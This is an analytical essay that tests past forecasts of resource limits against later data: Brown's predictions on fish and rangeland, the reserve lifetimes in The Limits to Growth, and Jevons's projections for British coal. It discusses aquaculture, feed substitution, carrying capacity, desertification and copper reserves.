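The forecast most people remember came from Lester Brown, founder of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group in Washington. In *Nature's Limit*, Brown (1995) cited FAO's old estimate that the oceans could not sustain a catch of more than 100 million tonnes a year. The world catch had reached 100 million tonnes in 1989 and then stayed at 97 to 99 million for four years, while FAO reported that all 17 of the main ocean fishing areas were at or beyond capacity. Population kept growing, so the catch per person had already fallen by 8 percent. Brown concluded that this decline would continue "indefinitely", or at least until population stopped growing, and that seafood prices would probably rise for just as long. He also expected grazing land, grain and fertilizer to reach limits.

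The comparison was mistaken because the ceiling was for the ocean alone, while the 100 million tonnes of 1989 included fish from lakes, rivers and farms, as Brown said himself. About 12 million tonnes of this came from aquaculture, the farming of fish and other aquatic animals. The ocean catch was still some way short of its supposed maximum, though it was about to stop growing.

The slip had little effect on Brown's account of wild fish, but it greatly affected his forecast of total supply because he applied the sea's limit to fish that did not come from the sea. The table compares 1989 with 2024, giving both what Brown's reasoning implied for 2024 and what actually happened. It excludes seaweed.

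| | 1989 | 2024 with the total still at 100 | 2024, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild catch (million tonnes) | 88 | | 92 |
| Farmed (million tonnes) | 12 | | 103 |
| Total (million tonnes) | 100 | 100 | 195 |
| World population (billions) | 5.2 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Kilograms per person | 19 | 12 | 24 |

If production had stayed at 100 million tonnes, there would now be about 12 kg for each person, a little over a third less than in 1989. Producers instead supplied about 24 kg. Some of this goes into animal feed, which leaves 21.3 kg for each person to eat, according to *World Fisheries and Aquaculture Production Reaches a Record High* (2026), a summary of the FAO report by JIRCAS, a Japanese research centre. Farms supply more than half of that 21.3 kg.

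Brown was right about wild fish alone. The catch per person fell by about a third, from about 17 kg in 1989 to about 11 kg in 2024. The supply of aquatic food also varies widely by continent. Asia has about 26 kg per person a year, while Africa, which has little fish farming, has only about 9 kg, less than the 12 kg that Brown's reasoning implied for the world.

### Whether fish became dearer

Fish had been getting more expensive for decades when Brown wrote. According to Huppert's figures, its price in American shops nearly tripled between 1955 and 1976, while overall food prices rose to 2.2 times their earlier level and poultry prices rose only 13 percent. Brown wrote that the world price of seafood, after inflation, had risen by nearly 4 percent a year in the decade to 1994. He had good reason to think that fixed supply and growing demand were pushing prices up.

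Trade figures allow a rough check on how prices changed after 1990. According to Garcia and Newton, about a third of the world's fish was traded internationally that year, for between 35 and 40 billion dollars. That is about $1.15 per kilogram of live fish, or about $2.75 at 2024 prices, adjusted by the American consumer price index. FAO's *Food Outlook* (2025) reports that 68.8 million tonnes were traded in 2024 for 184 billion dollars, which is $2.67 per kilogram. The real price was therefore about the same in 2024 as in 1990. If it had kept growing at 4 percent a year, it would have almost quadrupled.

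An average of this kind can mislead when the mix of goods changes. Here the mix shifted towards shrimp and salmon, which should have raised the average, so the lack of an increase is even stronger evidence.

FAO's price index covers the past decade better. It rose from an average of 100 in 2014–2016 to 121 in September 2025, while American consumer prices rose by about 36 percent, so fish became about 11 percent cheaper after inflation. Some fish still became more expensive during 2025. Prices rose for wild whitefish, largely because catches fell, and for small oily fish, while salmon became cheaper as farmers produced more. One year proves little, but this is roughly what we would expect if the limit on wild fish is real and farmed fish are a good substitute for only some of them.

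### A small part of the total

Aquaculture was an unmeasured substitute, meaning one that the forecaster's data omit, fold into a total or show as negligible. FAO already published separate figures for fish farms in the 1980s, but few people who wrote about the limits of the sea saw a reason to subtract them from the total.

A small source of supply can grow fast without adding much to the total. Around 1990 farms supplied about 12 percent of the world's fish, and their output was growing by nearly 10 percent a year. Multiplying their share by their growth rate shows that they added a little over 1 percent a year to the total supply. Population was growing by about 1.7 percent a year, so fish per person would have fallen even if the wild catch had held steady, and the wild catch was shrinking.

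But the farms' share keeps rising. With the same growth rates and a flat wild catch, supply per person starts to increase once farms provide about 18 percent of the total, which they did within a few years. Brown extended the trend in combined supply per person from the years when farms were still slightly too small to make up for the flat wild catch.

Brown had considered aquaculture. He wrote that farmed fish need about 2 kg of grain per kilogram, so keeping up the old growth in fish supply of 2 million tonnes a year would take an extra 4 million tonnes of grain every year. He doubted that farmers could spare it, but this forecast of scarcity was wrong too. Farmed output has since grown by an average of 2.6 million tonnes a year. If all of that growth had needed grain at Brown's rate, fish farms would now use about 180 million tonnes more grain a year than in 1989, while the world's annual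 grain harvest has grown by about a billion tonnes.

Earlier writers had dismissed fish farming as too expensive. Huppert, writing in the late 1970s, described an industry of about 4 million tonnes and doubted that intensive farming would ever compete with agriculture, or even with the "primitive hunting of fish with vessels". Developers were concentrating on lobster, shrimp and salmon, which are expensive and therefore sell in small volumes. He also reported a more hopeful view from 1972, when John Bardach, William McLarney and Ryther, who had also estimated the ocean's yield, suggested that existing farms could raise output tenfold in three decades if cost were no obstacle. By 2002 the world's farms were producing 35 to 40 million tonnes, so the hopeful view was nearly right.

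Grainger and Garcia nearly identified the problem in 1996. Their figures for marine production included about 6 million tonnes from sea farms, which they noted was important for shellfish but would have a "negligible influence" on projections for marine fish. This was reasonable for a study of the ocean, but most of the growth in fish farming was in freshwater ponds, which their data did not cover.

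### How farming grew

China's farmers now produce 56 percent of the world's farmed aquatic animals, or about 58 million tonnes, according to the Global Seafood Alliance's *Aquaculture now supplies most of the fish people eat* (2026). Chinese villages had kept carp in ponds for centuries, but they depended on young fish netted from rivers because several of the best species do not breed in still water. In 1958 Chinese researchers learned to make these species spawn by injecting them with hormones, and hatcheries could then supply as many young fish as farmers wanted.

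A traditional carp pond needs little bought feed. Farmers stock several species together. Silver carp strain microscopic plants from the water, grass carp eat cut grass, and common carp forage on the bottom. Manure fertilizes the water so more plants grow. In Ryther's formula, such a pond has one or two steps from plant to fish, compared with five for open-ocean tuna.

Economic policy then did as much as biology to expand fish farming. From the late 1970s, Chinese households could rent ponds and keep the profits, and in the mid-1980s the government let fish prices rise to market levels. Garcia and Newton report that China's total production, wild and farmed, grew from 3.1 million tonnes in 1970 to more than 15 million in 1992. They attribute the growth to sea farming, freer prices and a larger long-distance fleet. Farmers in Bangladesh and India expanded carp ponds, Vietnam built an export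 industry on a river catfish, and tilapia, a hardy African fish that eats almost anything, spread across the tropics. Salmon, which get most of the attention in rich countries, make up only a few percent of farmed tonnage.

These figures are uncertain. Hempel and Pauly, in *Fisheries and Fisheries Science in Their Search for Sustainability*, thought that over-reporting from East Asia had inflated the world's marine landings in the 1990s by about 10 million tonnes, and they wrote pointedly of the "reported" increase in aquaculture. But if China's present farmed output were overstated by a fifth, correcting it would lower the world total by about 12 million tonnes and supply per person from 24 kg to about 22.5 kg, still well above the 19 kg of 1989.

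### Fishmeal and fish oil

The supply of wild fish seemed to limit fish farming too. Salmon, shrimp and many other farmed animals ate pellets made from fishmeal and fish oil, which come from anchovies and other small wild fish. In 2000 the economist Rosamond Naylor and colleagues published a warning in *Nature*, "Effect of aquaculture on world fish supplies". They calculated that farmers used about 1.9 kg of wild fish to produce each kilogram of the main groups of animals raised on such feed. The figure was more than 3 kg for salmon and more than 5 kg for some sea fish.

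Naylor and colleagues found that aquaculture as a whole still added to the world's fish supply, thanks largely to carp and shellfish. They argued that it could go on doing so only if farmers used less wild fish, but they did not predict that fish farming would stop growing. A simple extrapolation would nonetheless have been alarming. Farmed output has more than tripled since then, and the supply of anchovies could not have grown that much.

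Instead, the use of fish for feed fell. In 1970, when aquaculture was tiny, factories turned 25.5 million tonnes of fish into meal and oil, mainly for chickens and pigs. In 2024 the amount of fish used for feed was 16.4 million tonnes, according to FAO. As fish farmers bid for a limited supply of fishmeal, poultry and pig farmers switched to soybean meal, which Huppert had already identified as fishmeal's main competitor. Feed companies then made the same switch in fish feed, adding the amino acids that soy lacks and treating the plant protein to make it digestible. They also began to use the heads, guts and bones left over from fish processing.

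Norwegian salmon feed shows how far this went and where it became difficult. The feed was roughly 65 percent fishmeal and 24 percent fish oil in 1990, but only about 12 percent fishmeal and 10 percent fish oil by 2020. Suppose a salmon needs 1.2 kg of feed per kilogram of growth, and 100 kg of anchovies yield 22.5 kg of meal and 5 kg of oil.

| Salmon feed | Wild fish needed for the meal in 1 kg of salmon | Wild fish needed for the oil in 1 kg of salmon |
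|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 3.5 kg | 5.8 kg |
| 2020 | 0.6 kg | 2.4 kg |

The same anchovies provide both meal and oil, so the larger figure in each row determines how much anchovy is needed. In both years that figure is for oil, which was therefore the limiting input in the sense of Liebig's law. By 2020 a salmon farmer who used no fishmeal would still have needed 2.4 kg of anchovies per kilogram of salmon, or somewhat less with oil from processing waste.

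Naylor and colleagues returned to the subject in 2021, in "A 20-year retrospective review of global aquaculture". The ratio for fed species had fallen from 1.9 to about 0.28, so farmers now produced several times as much fish as the wild fish they used. The ratio fell partly because feed improved and partly because farming of carp, tilapia and catfish grew, and these species need almost no wild fish. The catch of small fish for meal and oil had dropped from 23 to 16 million tonnes a year, while the output of fed fish had tripled.

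The review did not describe the problem as solved. Salmon need the long-chain omega-3 fats in fish oil, and these fats are a large part of why doctors recommend eating salmon. Ordinary vegetable oils do not contain them, so the omega-3 content of Scottish farmed salmon fell by about half between 2006 and 2015 as feed companies used more rapeseed oil. Producers can now get the same fats from cultivated algae and genetically modified oilseeds, but the quantities are still small, and the price of fish oil rose to a record when Peru cancelled an anchovy season in 2023. Feed crops also take up farmland, so some of the pressure has moved from the sea to soybean fields.

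Fish farming also faces local limits. Disease ruined much of China's shrimp crop in 1993, and Garcia and Newton thought shrimp farms in parts of Asia had already reached the most their surroundings could support without more expensive methods. Parasites, pollution and a shortage of suitable sites still hold farmers back in many places. Growth in farmed production has slowed from nearly 10 percent a year in the 1990s to between 2 and 3 percent. FAO expects total production of aquatic animals to reach 214 million tonnes in 2034, which would keep production at about 24 kg per person for a population of 8.8 billion.

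## Grazing land and the supply of meat

Brown made the same forecast for rangeland as for fish. Rangeland is land where livestock graze the natural vegetation, mostly in places too dry for crops. In the mid-1990s, Brown wrote in *Earth is running out of room* that rangelands were "being grazed at or beyond capacity on every continent". He concluded that they would produce little more beef and mutton than they already did, so the supply per person would "decline indefinitely" as population grew. He argued that any further growth in food would have to come from cropland, and gave several reasons to doubt that cropland could provide it.

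### Beef per person since 1961

Production of every kind of meat has at least doubled since 1961, but beef and mutton production has grown slightly more slowly than population. The totals below are FAO figures from the Irish Farmers Journal, and the amounts per person are those totals divided by world population.

| | 1961 (million tonnes) | 2022 (million tonnes) | 1961 (kg per person) | 2022 (kg per person) |
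|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 27.6 | 66.1 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Sheep meat | 5 | 11.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Pig meat | 24.7 | 123 | 8.0 | 15.3 |
| Poultry | 7.5 | 128.3 | 2.4 | 16.0 |

Heath reports in the magazine Geographical that the supply of all meat rose from 25 kg to 47 kg per person over the same period. Nearly all of the increase was pork and poultry. Brown also expected rangelands to limit the supply of milk. Milk production reached 985 million tonnes in 2024, according to FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025). That is about 120 kg per person, compared with about 110 kg in 1961.

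Brown was partly right about beef. Beef per person rose to about 11 kg in the mid-1970s and had slipped to about 10 kg by 1990. Cattle supplied 24 percent of the world's meat in 2000 and 19 percent in 2022, according to FAO's *World production of meat, main items* (2024), which works out at about 9 kg and 8.5 kg per person. The decline that Brown projected forward did continue, but in three decades it has reduced the supply per person by only about a sixth. Sheep meat is no scarcer per person than it was in 1990.

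A shortage of grass was probably not the main reason for the fall in beef. Much of it came in the 1990s, when beef production in the former Soviet Union roughly halved from nearly 9 million tonnes a year. That alone cut the world's supply by about 0.7 kg per person. Soviet cattle had depended heavily on subsidised grain. Tables that FAO compiled in the mid-1990s show industrial farms producing a third of the beef and mutton in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, compared with 9 percent worldwide. The world price of beef also fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 2000, whereas a shortage should have raised it. In rich countries, many people were eating chicken instead.

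Beef supply per person shows little sign of recovering. The Irish Farmers Journal reports that world beef production grew by just under 1 percent in 2025, slightly less than population. It also reports that the FAO thinks production could fall in 2026 as ranchers in Brazil and the United States keep more animals to rebuild their herds. A ten-year outlook in 3tres3's *Global meat consumption growth to slow over next decade* projects that beef consumption will grow by 8 percent, roughly in line with population.

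Brown's forecast was specifically about meat from rangelands, which nobody records separately. The Earth Policy Institute (2002), a research group Brown had founded the year before, attributed about four fifths of the world's beef and mutton to animals that forage on rangelands. McNamara, in *The Pasture Problem*, estimates that grazing provides almost half of the feed for cattle, sheep and goats. Both figures can be right, because a steer may graze for most of its life and then put on much of its weight eating grain. But if beef per person fell while cattle were getting more of their food from crops, the amount of beef per person that came from grass must have fallen faster. So Brown was probably right about rangeland meat, though readers could infer little from his forecast about how much meat people would have.

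### Ways round the limit on grass

Pigs and chickens cannot live on grass, so the limit on rangeland does not apply to them. They need grain and oilseeds, but convert them to meat much more efficiently than cattle do. Brown estimated that it takes 2 kg of grain to produce a kilogram of poultry, 4 kg for pork and 7 kg for beef added in a feedlot, a yard where cattle eat grain before slaughter. By these ratios, the growth in pork and poultry production since 1961 needed about 635 million tonnes of grain a year. The same weight of feedlot beef would have needed more than 1,500 million tonnes a year, about half of the world's present cereal harvest.

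Brown repeated the rangeland forecast in 2004, in the Earth Policy Institute's *Moving Up the Food Chain Efficiently*, and added that future growth in animal protein would come "largely from feeding". He also explained that mixing soybean meal with grain lets an animal turn much more of the grain into meat. He was right that the growth would have to come from cropland, but grain yields kept rising and cropland produced more than he expected.

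Farmers also got more meat and milk from each animal. A steer uses most of its food to stay alive, so a slow-growing one eats far more by the time it is slaughtered. A steer that needs 6 kg of feed a day to maintain its weight would use 3.3 tonnes for upkeep if it reached slaughter weight at 18 months, but 11 tonnes if it lost weight every dry season and took five years. McNamara cites an estimate that developing countries use nearly five times as much feed per kilogram of beef as rich ones. Better feed, veterinary care and breeding raised the world's average output of meat and milk per animal by a third between 1961 and 2013.

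Over the same period, the number of animals per hectare of pasture rose by 76 percent. This does not by itself disprove the claim that the land was full, because many of those animals ate maize, silage or straw grown elsewhere. Better pasture also provided some extra grass. In Brazil, for example, ranchers limed the acid soils of the savanna and sowed African grasses, and the country's sown pasture grew from about 30 million hectares in 1970 to about 100 million in 2006.

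The world's total area of pasture has begun to shrink. It fell by 150 million hectares, or about 4 percent, between 2001 and 2023, to 3,200 million, according to FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025). Growth in feed crops partly offset this decline. The Breakthrough Institute's *Achieving Peak Pasture* estimates that cropland for cattle feed grew by 25 million hectares between 2000 and 2016, while pasture shrank by 74 million. The institute, an American research group that favours intensive farming, also calculates that at 1961 efficiency the world would have needed over 4 billion more hectares of pasture in 2016. That is nearly a third of the earth's land, and people would have eaten less beef long before pasture expanded that much.

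FAO's pasture figures are not very reliable, because countries define pasture differently. McNamara finds that independent estimates, which also use satellite data, show the area falling but differ on its size. Although the world total is falling, pasture has expanded in the tropics, where ranchers have overcome the limit on grazing land by clearing forest. McNamara attributes as much as 70 percent of deforestation in the Amazon to ranching.

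Sub-Saharan Africa has gained least. Its supply of meat, milk and eggs per person has hardly changed since 1961, with exceptions such as milk in Kenya and poultry in South Africa, according to Farming News' *FAO*, which summarizes the same 2026 report that Heath and the Irish Farmers Journal used. Most African herders have little grain to spare for animals, so grass limits their production much more than it does in Europe or the United States.

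### How many animals the land can feed

Brown's forecast depended on knowing how many animals the rangelands could carry. The usual calculation is

number of animals = (area × grass grown per hectare × usable share) / yearly feed per animal.

The usable share of the grass is the part that animals can eat without weakening the plants. In this example, 10,000 hectares of land grow a tonne of dry grass per hectare in an average year. A small cow of 250 kg eats about 2.5 percent of its weight a day, or 2.3 tonnes a year. The table shows how many cows the land can feed.

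| Year | Grass per hectare | If cows can eat 30% | If cows can eat 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 500 kg | 660 | 1,100 |
| Average | 1,000 kg | 1,320 | 2,190 |
| Wet | 1,500 kg | 1,970 | 3,290 |

In an average year, a herd of 2,000 is 9 percent below capacity if half of the forage is counted as usable, and 52 percent above it if only 30 percent is. Range managers have used both values. The Earth Policy Institute wrote that Africa's livestock often exceed the capacity of the grassland "by half or more", but the choice of usable share could have accounted for the whole excess.

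Rainfall makes an even larger difference. In the example, the land can feed three times as many cows in a wet year as in a drought, and a herd can't triple and shrink to match. In 1988 the ecologists Ellis and Swift argued that in very dry country the average is close to meaningless. They had spent nine years studying the Ngisonyoka, a group of Turkana herders in northern Kenya. In central Turkana, rainfall had been at least a third below average in 13 of the previous 50 years, and a two-year drought in 1979–80 killed between 50 and 70 percent of the livestock in parts of the district.

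Overgrazing could hardly explain such losses. In a good year the Ngisonyoka's animals ate only 10 to 12 percent of the forage. If half the forage is counted as usable, the usual calculation would have allowed herds more than four times as large. Dry grass contains too little protein for animals to keep their weight, however much of it there is. Once the rains failed, the animals began to starve, and the length of the drought mattered more than the size of the herds. Some herds were back to their old size within four years, because goats and sheep breed quickly and herders brought back cattle they had moved out of the district.

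Governments and aid agencies believed that herders kept too many animals, and had tried to reduce herds and settle each group on its own tract of land. The Ngisonyoka survived droughts by splitting their herds and moving them into country that they left empty in normal years, and Ellis and Swift concluded that fixed boundaries would have prevented this. *Range Ecology at Disequilibrium*, a 1993 book edited by Roy Behnke, Ian Scoones and Carol Kerven, extended the argument to other African rangelands.

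Critics accepted that drought kills livestock but argued that grazing can still do harm. Andrew Illius and Tim O'Connor pointed out in 1999 that herds survive the dry season on small areas such as riverbanks and swamps. The forage there limits how many animals survive, so a larger herd leaves less food for each animal. Heavy grazing can also damage these areas even when most of the range has plenty of grass. Ellis and Swift had already acknowledged that animals compete for the best forage, though they thought the effect was small.

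How useful a carrying capacity is depends on how much rainfall varies from year to year. In 2012 Henrik von Wehrden and colleagues reviewed studies of grazing from around the world and found the typical pattern of damage around wells and settlements only where rainfall was fairly steady. A carrying capacity is a reasonable guide for a ranch in a wetter savanna but a poor one for Turkana, where rain is erratic. Brown's statement about every continent ignored this difference.

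### The Sahel and the advancing desert

The Sahel is the belt of dry grassland along the southern edge of the Sahara. Severe droughts from the late 1960s caused famine there, and many people blamed herders for turning pasture into desert. In 1975 the ecologist Hugh Lamprey surveyed the edge of the desert in northern Sudan for the United Nations and compared it with a map from 1958. The edge had moved south by 90 to 100 km in 17 years, or about 5.5 km a year. At that speed the desert would by now have advanced another 280 km and covered much of the Sahel.

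*The myth of the marching desert* (Forse, 1989) reports the objections of two London geographers, Clive Agnew and Andrew Warren. Lamprey had drawn a trend through two points, 1958 and 1975. The 1958 boundary rested on records from very few weather stations, and 1975 was a drought year.

American spy photographs later made a longer comparison possible. Schlesinger and Gramenopoulos (1996), in *Archival photographs show no climate-induced changes in woody vegetation in the Sudan*, counted trees at eleven sites in Darfur, in western Sudan, on pictures taken between 1943 and 1994. One plot had 228 trees in 1943 and 268 in 1992. The northernmost site, in the desert, gained trees, and no other site showed a statistically significant change. The researchers chose places without visible farming or woodcutting to test whether drought had moved the desert, so their counts are little use for judging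 damage by people. Trees also respond slowly to drought. Tree numbers tended to fall at the sites just south of Lamprey's boundary, and the researchers acknowledged that a larger sample might make that decline significant.

Satellites have measured the greenness of the Sahel since 1981, and most of it has become greener, so the desert has not been advancing steadily by several kilometres a year. The greening doesn't prove that the land has fully recovered, because the record starts in one of the driest periods of the century and rainfall then increased. The rainfall trend since the wet 1950s is still downward. Increased rain explains only about half of the area that became greener between 2001 and 2020. Higher carbon dioxide, which helps plants use less water, probably contributed, as did farmers in Niger who let trees regrow in their fields.

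Rangeland that looks greener in satellite images may also feed fewer animals, because the added green may be shrubs that cattle won't eat. Satellites cannot easily distinguish these from grass. D'Adamo et al. found that where southern African rangelands became greener between 1982 and 2015, woody cover increased by 4.4 percent and short vegetation decreased by 3.4 percent, leaving less for livestock. Field studies in the Sahel found more grass on sandy soils in Mali, but several long-term surveys cited in START's *Desertification and Re-Greening of the Sahel* found fewer plant species than before.

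### Recent estimates of degradation and climate limits

Estimates of how much rangeland is in poor condition vary with the definition. The United Nations Convention to Combat Desertification put it at up to 50 percent in 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Degradation of Earth’s Vast Rangelands Threatens Food Security, Livelihoods of Billions*. FAO classes 13 percent of grazing land as degraded by heavy human pressure and another 34 percent as in reduced condition because of overgrazing and herds that move too little, according to Agriland's *Global land area for grazing and fodder reduced by 191m hectares*. The two estimates also cover different land, because the convention counts tundra and deserts as rangeland. Its rangeland makes up more than half of the earth's land surface, while FAO's pasture covers about a quarter.

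Such totals deserve some suspicion, because a 1991 global survey of expert opinion classed the entire Sahel as severely degraded. Measurements of particular regions are more informative. The Great Green Wall is an African project to restore land across the Sahel. The Aerospace Information Research Institute's *Africa's Great Green Wall Holds Great Potential for Land Degradation Neutrality* (2025) reports that between 2013 and 2022, land degraded on 4.9 percent of the project area and recovered on 3.4 percent. More than nine tenths of the area neither degraded nor recovered.

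Mongolia's land looks much worse. A recent government assessment found that desertification or degradation had affected nearly 82 percent of the country, according to the International Land Coalition's *New pastoralist land rights data* (2026). After state farming ended, herders increased their livestock from about 26 million in 1990 to about 70 million in 2019. The harsh winter of 2023–24 then killed more than 7 million animals. As in Turkana, weather caused the deaths, but Mongolia's herds had grown so much that overgrazing is a far more plausible cause of the damage to the land.

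Climate change could lower the limit on grazing by making land unsuitable for it. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Climate change could halve areas suitable for cattle, sheep and goat farming* (2026) summarises a study by Li and colleagues, who identified the range of temperature, rainfall, humidity and wind in which grazing now does well and mapped where those conditions will exist in 2100. Depending on emissions, 36 to 50 percent of the land now suitable for grazing would lose those conditions by then. CarbonCopy's *About 50% of viable grazing land can be gone by 2100* (2026) reports that the loss in Africa could reach 65 percent if fossil fuel use keeps growing.

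This is an exhaustion forecast too, and it assumes that livestock will still need the climates where people keep them now. Herders have adapted before, for example by replacing cattle with camels. Prajal Pradhan, who co-wrote the study, told Rural 21 that switching species and moving herds will no longer be enough because "the changes are just too big". The study also measures land rather than meat, and over the past two decades the world has produced more beef from less pasture. Producers did that mostly with feed crops and better-fed animals, which few herders in the Sahel or Turkana can afford.

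## Coal, oil and minerals: reserves treated as a fixed stock

Coal, oil and metal ores do not grow back as fish and grass do, so a forecast of when they will run out depends on how much people will eventually extract and how much they use each year. Nobody knows the eventual total, so forecasters have usually used reserves instead, which change with prices, technology and how much companies spend on exploration.

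### Reserves, resources and the crust

Reserves are the identified part of a deposit that companies can extract profitably with present methods and prices. Resources also include known deposits that are currently unprofitable, and deposits that geologists expect to exist but have not found. The total in the earth's crust is far larger. The first three copper figures below come from *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), a short US Geological Survey (USGS) summary. The last is a rough calculation from the average composition of rock.

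| Copper | Billion tonnes | Years at the 2025 rate of mining |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 0.98 | 43 |
| Identified resources, including reserves | 1.5 | 65 |
| Undiscovered resources | 3.5 | 150 |
| Top kilometre of the continents | about 10,000 | over 400,000 |

Hardly any of the copper in the last row will ever be worth mining, because a tonne of ordinary rock contains only about 30 grams of copper, compared with about 6 kg in a tonne of typical copper ore. The most that could ever be mined lies somewhere between the first row and the last, depending on what people will pay for copper and how cheaply miners can extract it from low-grade rock.

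Reserves are small partly because companies have little reason to make them larger. To turn a suspected deposit into reserves, a company must drill many holes and analyse the samples. It pays for this now and earns nothing until it sells the metal. At an interest rate of 8 percent, a dollar that arrives in 50 years is worth about two cents today. A company that already has 30 years of ore would usually do better to spend its money on something else. Mining uses up reserves while new drilling adds to them, so the total can stay at a few decades' supply for a very long time.

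### Two formulas and a table from 1972

If *R* is the reserves and *C* is the amount used each year, the static lifetime is *R*/*C*. This assumes that use never changes. If use grows at a rate *g*, it reaches *C*e^(*gt*) after *t* years, and the total used by year *T* is *C*(e^(*gT*) − 1)/*g*. Setting that total equal to *R* gives the lifetime under growth:

*T* = ln(1 + *gR*/*C*) / *g*.

The most famous use of these formulas is a table in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows and three colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome, an international group of industrialists and scientists. The reserves and growth rates came from the US Bureau of Mines. These are some of the table's results, in years.

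| | Static lifetime | With growth | With growth and five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 31 | 55 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |

Copper reserves equaled 36 years of consumption at a constant rate (*R*/*C* = 36), but consumption was growing by 4.6% a year (*g* = 0.046). With that growth, the reserves would last ln(1 + 0.046 × 36)/0.046, or 21 years. Five times the reserves would last ln(1 + 0.046 × 180)/0.046, or 48 years.

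In the last column, finding more ore seems to make little difference. If use grows 4.6 percent a year, doubling the stock never adds more than 15 years, because use doubles in that time. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the growth rate.

By the table's figures, counted from 1970, copper reserves would run out in 1991, or in 2018 if they were five times as large. The table put them at 308 million tons, apparently American short tons, which is about 280 million tonnes. Miners have since produced roughly 700 million tonnes, and by Flanagan's figures 980 million tonnes of reserves remain. Together that is six times the 1970 reserves, so even the table's fivefold assumption was too low. The gap is wider for gold, since miners have produced more than ten times the reserves listed in 1972.

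The growth rate was wrong too. Copper mining grew by about 2.4 percent a year between 1970 and 2025. If Meadows and her colleagues had used that rate with the reserves of 1970, they would have forecast exhaustion in 1996 instead of 1991. With six times the reserves but their growth rate of 4.6 percent, they would have forecast it in 2022. Neither correction alone would have made the forecast right, though the error in the stock mattered more.

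At the present rate of mining, copper reserves would last 43 years, which is longer than in 1970. But miners now work much poorer ore than a century ago, so they have to dig up and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Better machinery has so far offset much of the extra cost. The record of metal prices is a better test of scarcity than the lifetime of reserves.

Writers disagree about whether the table was a forecast. Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth* treats it as a list of dates when resources would run out. Jancovici, in *The limits to growth*, replies that it only recorded what people knew at the time. He points out that oil companies reporting 40 years of reserves are not predicting that oil will run out in 40 years.

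Jancovici has a point. Meadows and her colleagues wrote that actual availability would depend on ore grades, mining technology, prices and substitutes. When they allowed for these in a computer model of chromium, its projected lifetime rose from 95 to 125 years. The book's main argument rested on a different model, World3, not on the table. But they also called the figures with growth the "probable lifetime" of each resource if growth continued, and they made forecasts in the text. They thought that the world did not have enough platinum, gold, zinc and lead to meet demand, and that silver, tin and uranium might be scarce by 2000 even at higher prices. These warnings were wrong. Their broadest forecast, that most important minerals would be extremely costly within a century if demand kept growing exponentially, runs until 2072.

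### Jevons and British coal

The English economist William Stanley Jevons had done the same arithmetic for coal a century earlier, and was more careful about what it meant. British output was growing by about 3.5 percent a year. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons calculated that at this rate it would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 2,607 million tons in 1961, and would total about 100 billion tons over 110 years. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface. This would have lasted nearly a thousand years at the 1861 rate, but only 103 years if output kept growing.

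Jevons argued that coal would become expensive long before Britain's seams were empty, because miners would have to go deeper. He concluded that consumption could therefore never reach the levels that would exhaust them in the 1960s. In the preface to the second edition of *The Coal Question*, he calls the mines "literally inexhaustible". He expected the price of fuel to rise, perhaps within a lifetime, until British manufacturers could no longer compete with countries whose coal was easier to mine.

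Jevons also argued that more efficient engines would not save coal. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two thirds, but their total consumption had then risen tenfold because cheaper iron was put to so many new uses. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox. The effect is real, but its size varies greatly between uses; a household that is already warm, for example, will not burn ten times as much gas because it has a more efficient boiler.

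Unlike many later forecasters, Jevons gave a whole chapter to possible substitutes. He rejected nearly all of them.

- Wind was too irregular and too weak. The ironworks at Dowlais in Wales would have needed 1,000 large windmills.
- Good sites for water power were scarce, and tidal basins would fill with silt.
- To replace coal with wood, Britain would need forests two and a half times its own area.
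- Electricity could carry power but was not a source of it. Making hydrogen with wind-driven generators would waste most of the energy, and the gas would be hard to store.
- Petroleum was better than coal for many purposes, but Jevons thought it was "the Essence of Coal", distilled from coal underground, and even scarcer.

Much of Jevons's case against substitutes for coal was sensible in 1865. His mistake was to assume that steam engines would keep improving while windmills and water wheels were close to their limits. One large offshore wind turbine now produces about as much power on average as all the engines at the Dowlais ironworks did. He was also wrong that petroleum came from coal, since most of it formed from marine plankton. He allowed that people might one day collect "the sunbeams", but thought this would be no comfort to Britain, which had no special advantage in sunshine.

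Jevons's projection held for a decade and then ran too high. The figures are in millions of tons.

| Year | Jevons's projection | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 118 | 117 |
| 1881 | 166 | 154 |
| 1891 | 235 | 185 |
| 1901 | 331 | 219 |
| 1911 | 467 | 272 |
| 1961 | 2,607 | about 190 |

Jevons's figure for 1871, 117.9 million tons, was close to the 117.4 million tons of output in FRED's historical series *Coal Production for United Kingdom*. Output peaked at 292 million tonnes in 1913, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019).

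Britain's coal exports shrank after the First World War as other countries mined more coal and ships changed to oil. Its own use kept growing until 1956, when it peaked at 221 million tonnes. Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal* (2024) attributes the later decline to North Sea gas, the end of steam railways, the loss of heavy industry and the Clean Air Act, which Parliament passed after smog killed thousands of Londoners in 1952. Power stations kept burning coal until gas, and then renewables and a price on carbon, displaced it. The last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024.

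Britain mined only 120,000 tonnes of coal in 2025, according to *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2026), a chapter of DUKES, the government's energy statistics. The latest official estimate, from 2024, puts the coal that could still be mined economically at about 3.8 billion tonnes. Dividing that by 2025 output gives a static lifetime of about 32,000 years. This is absurd as a forecast, and the figure is so high only because almost nobody wants the coal.

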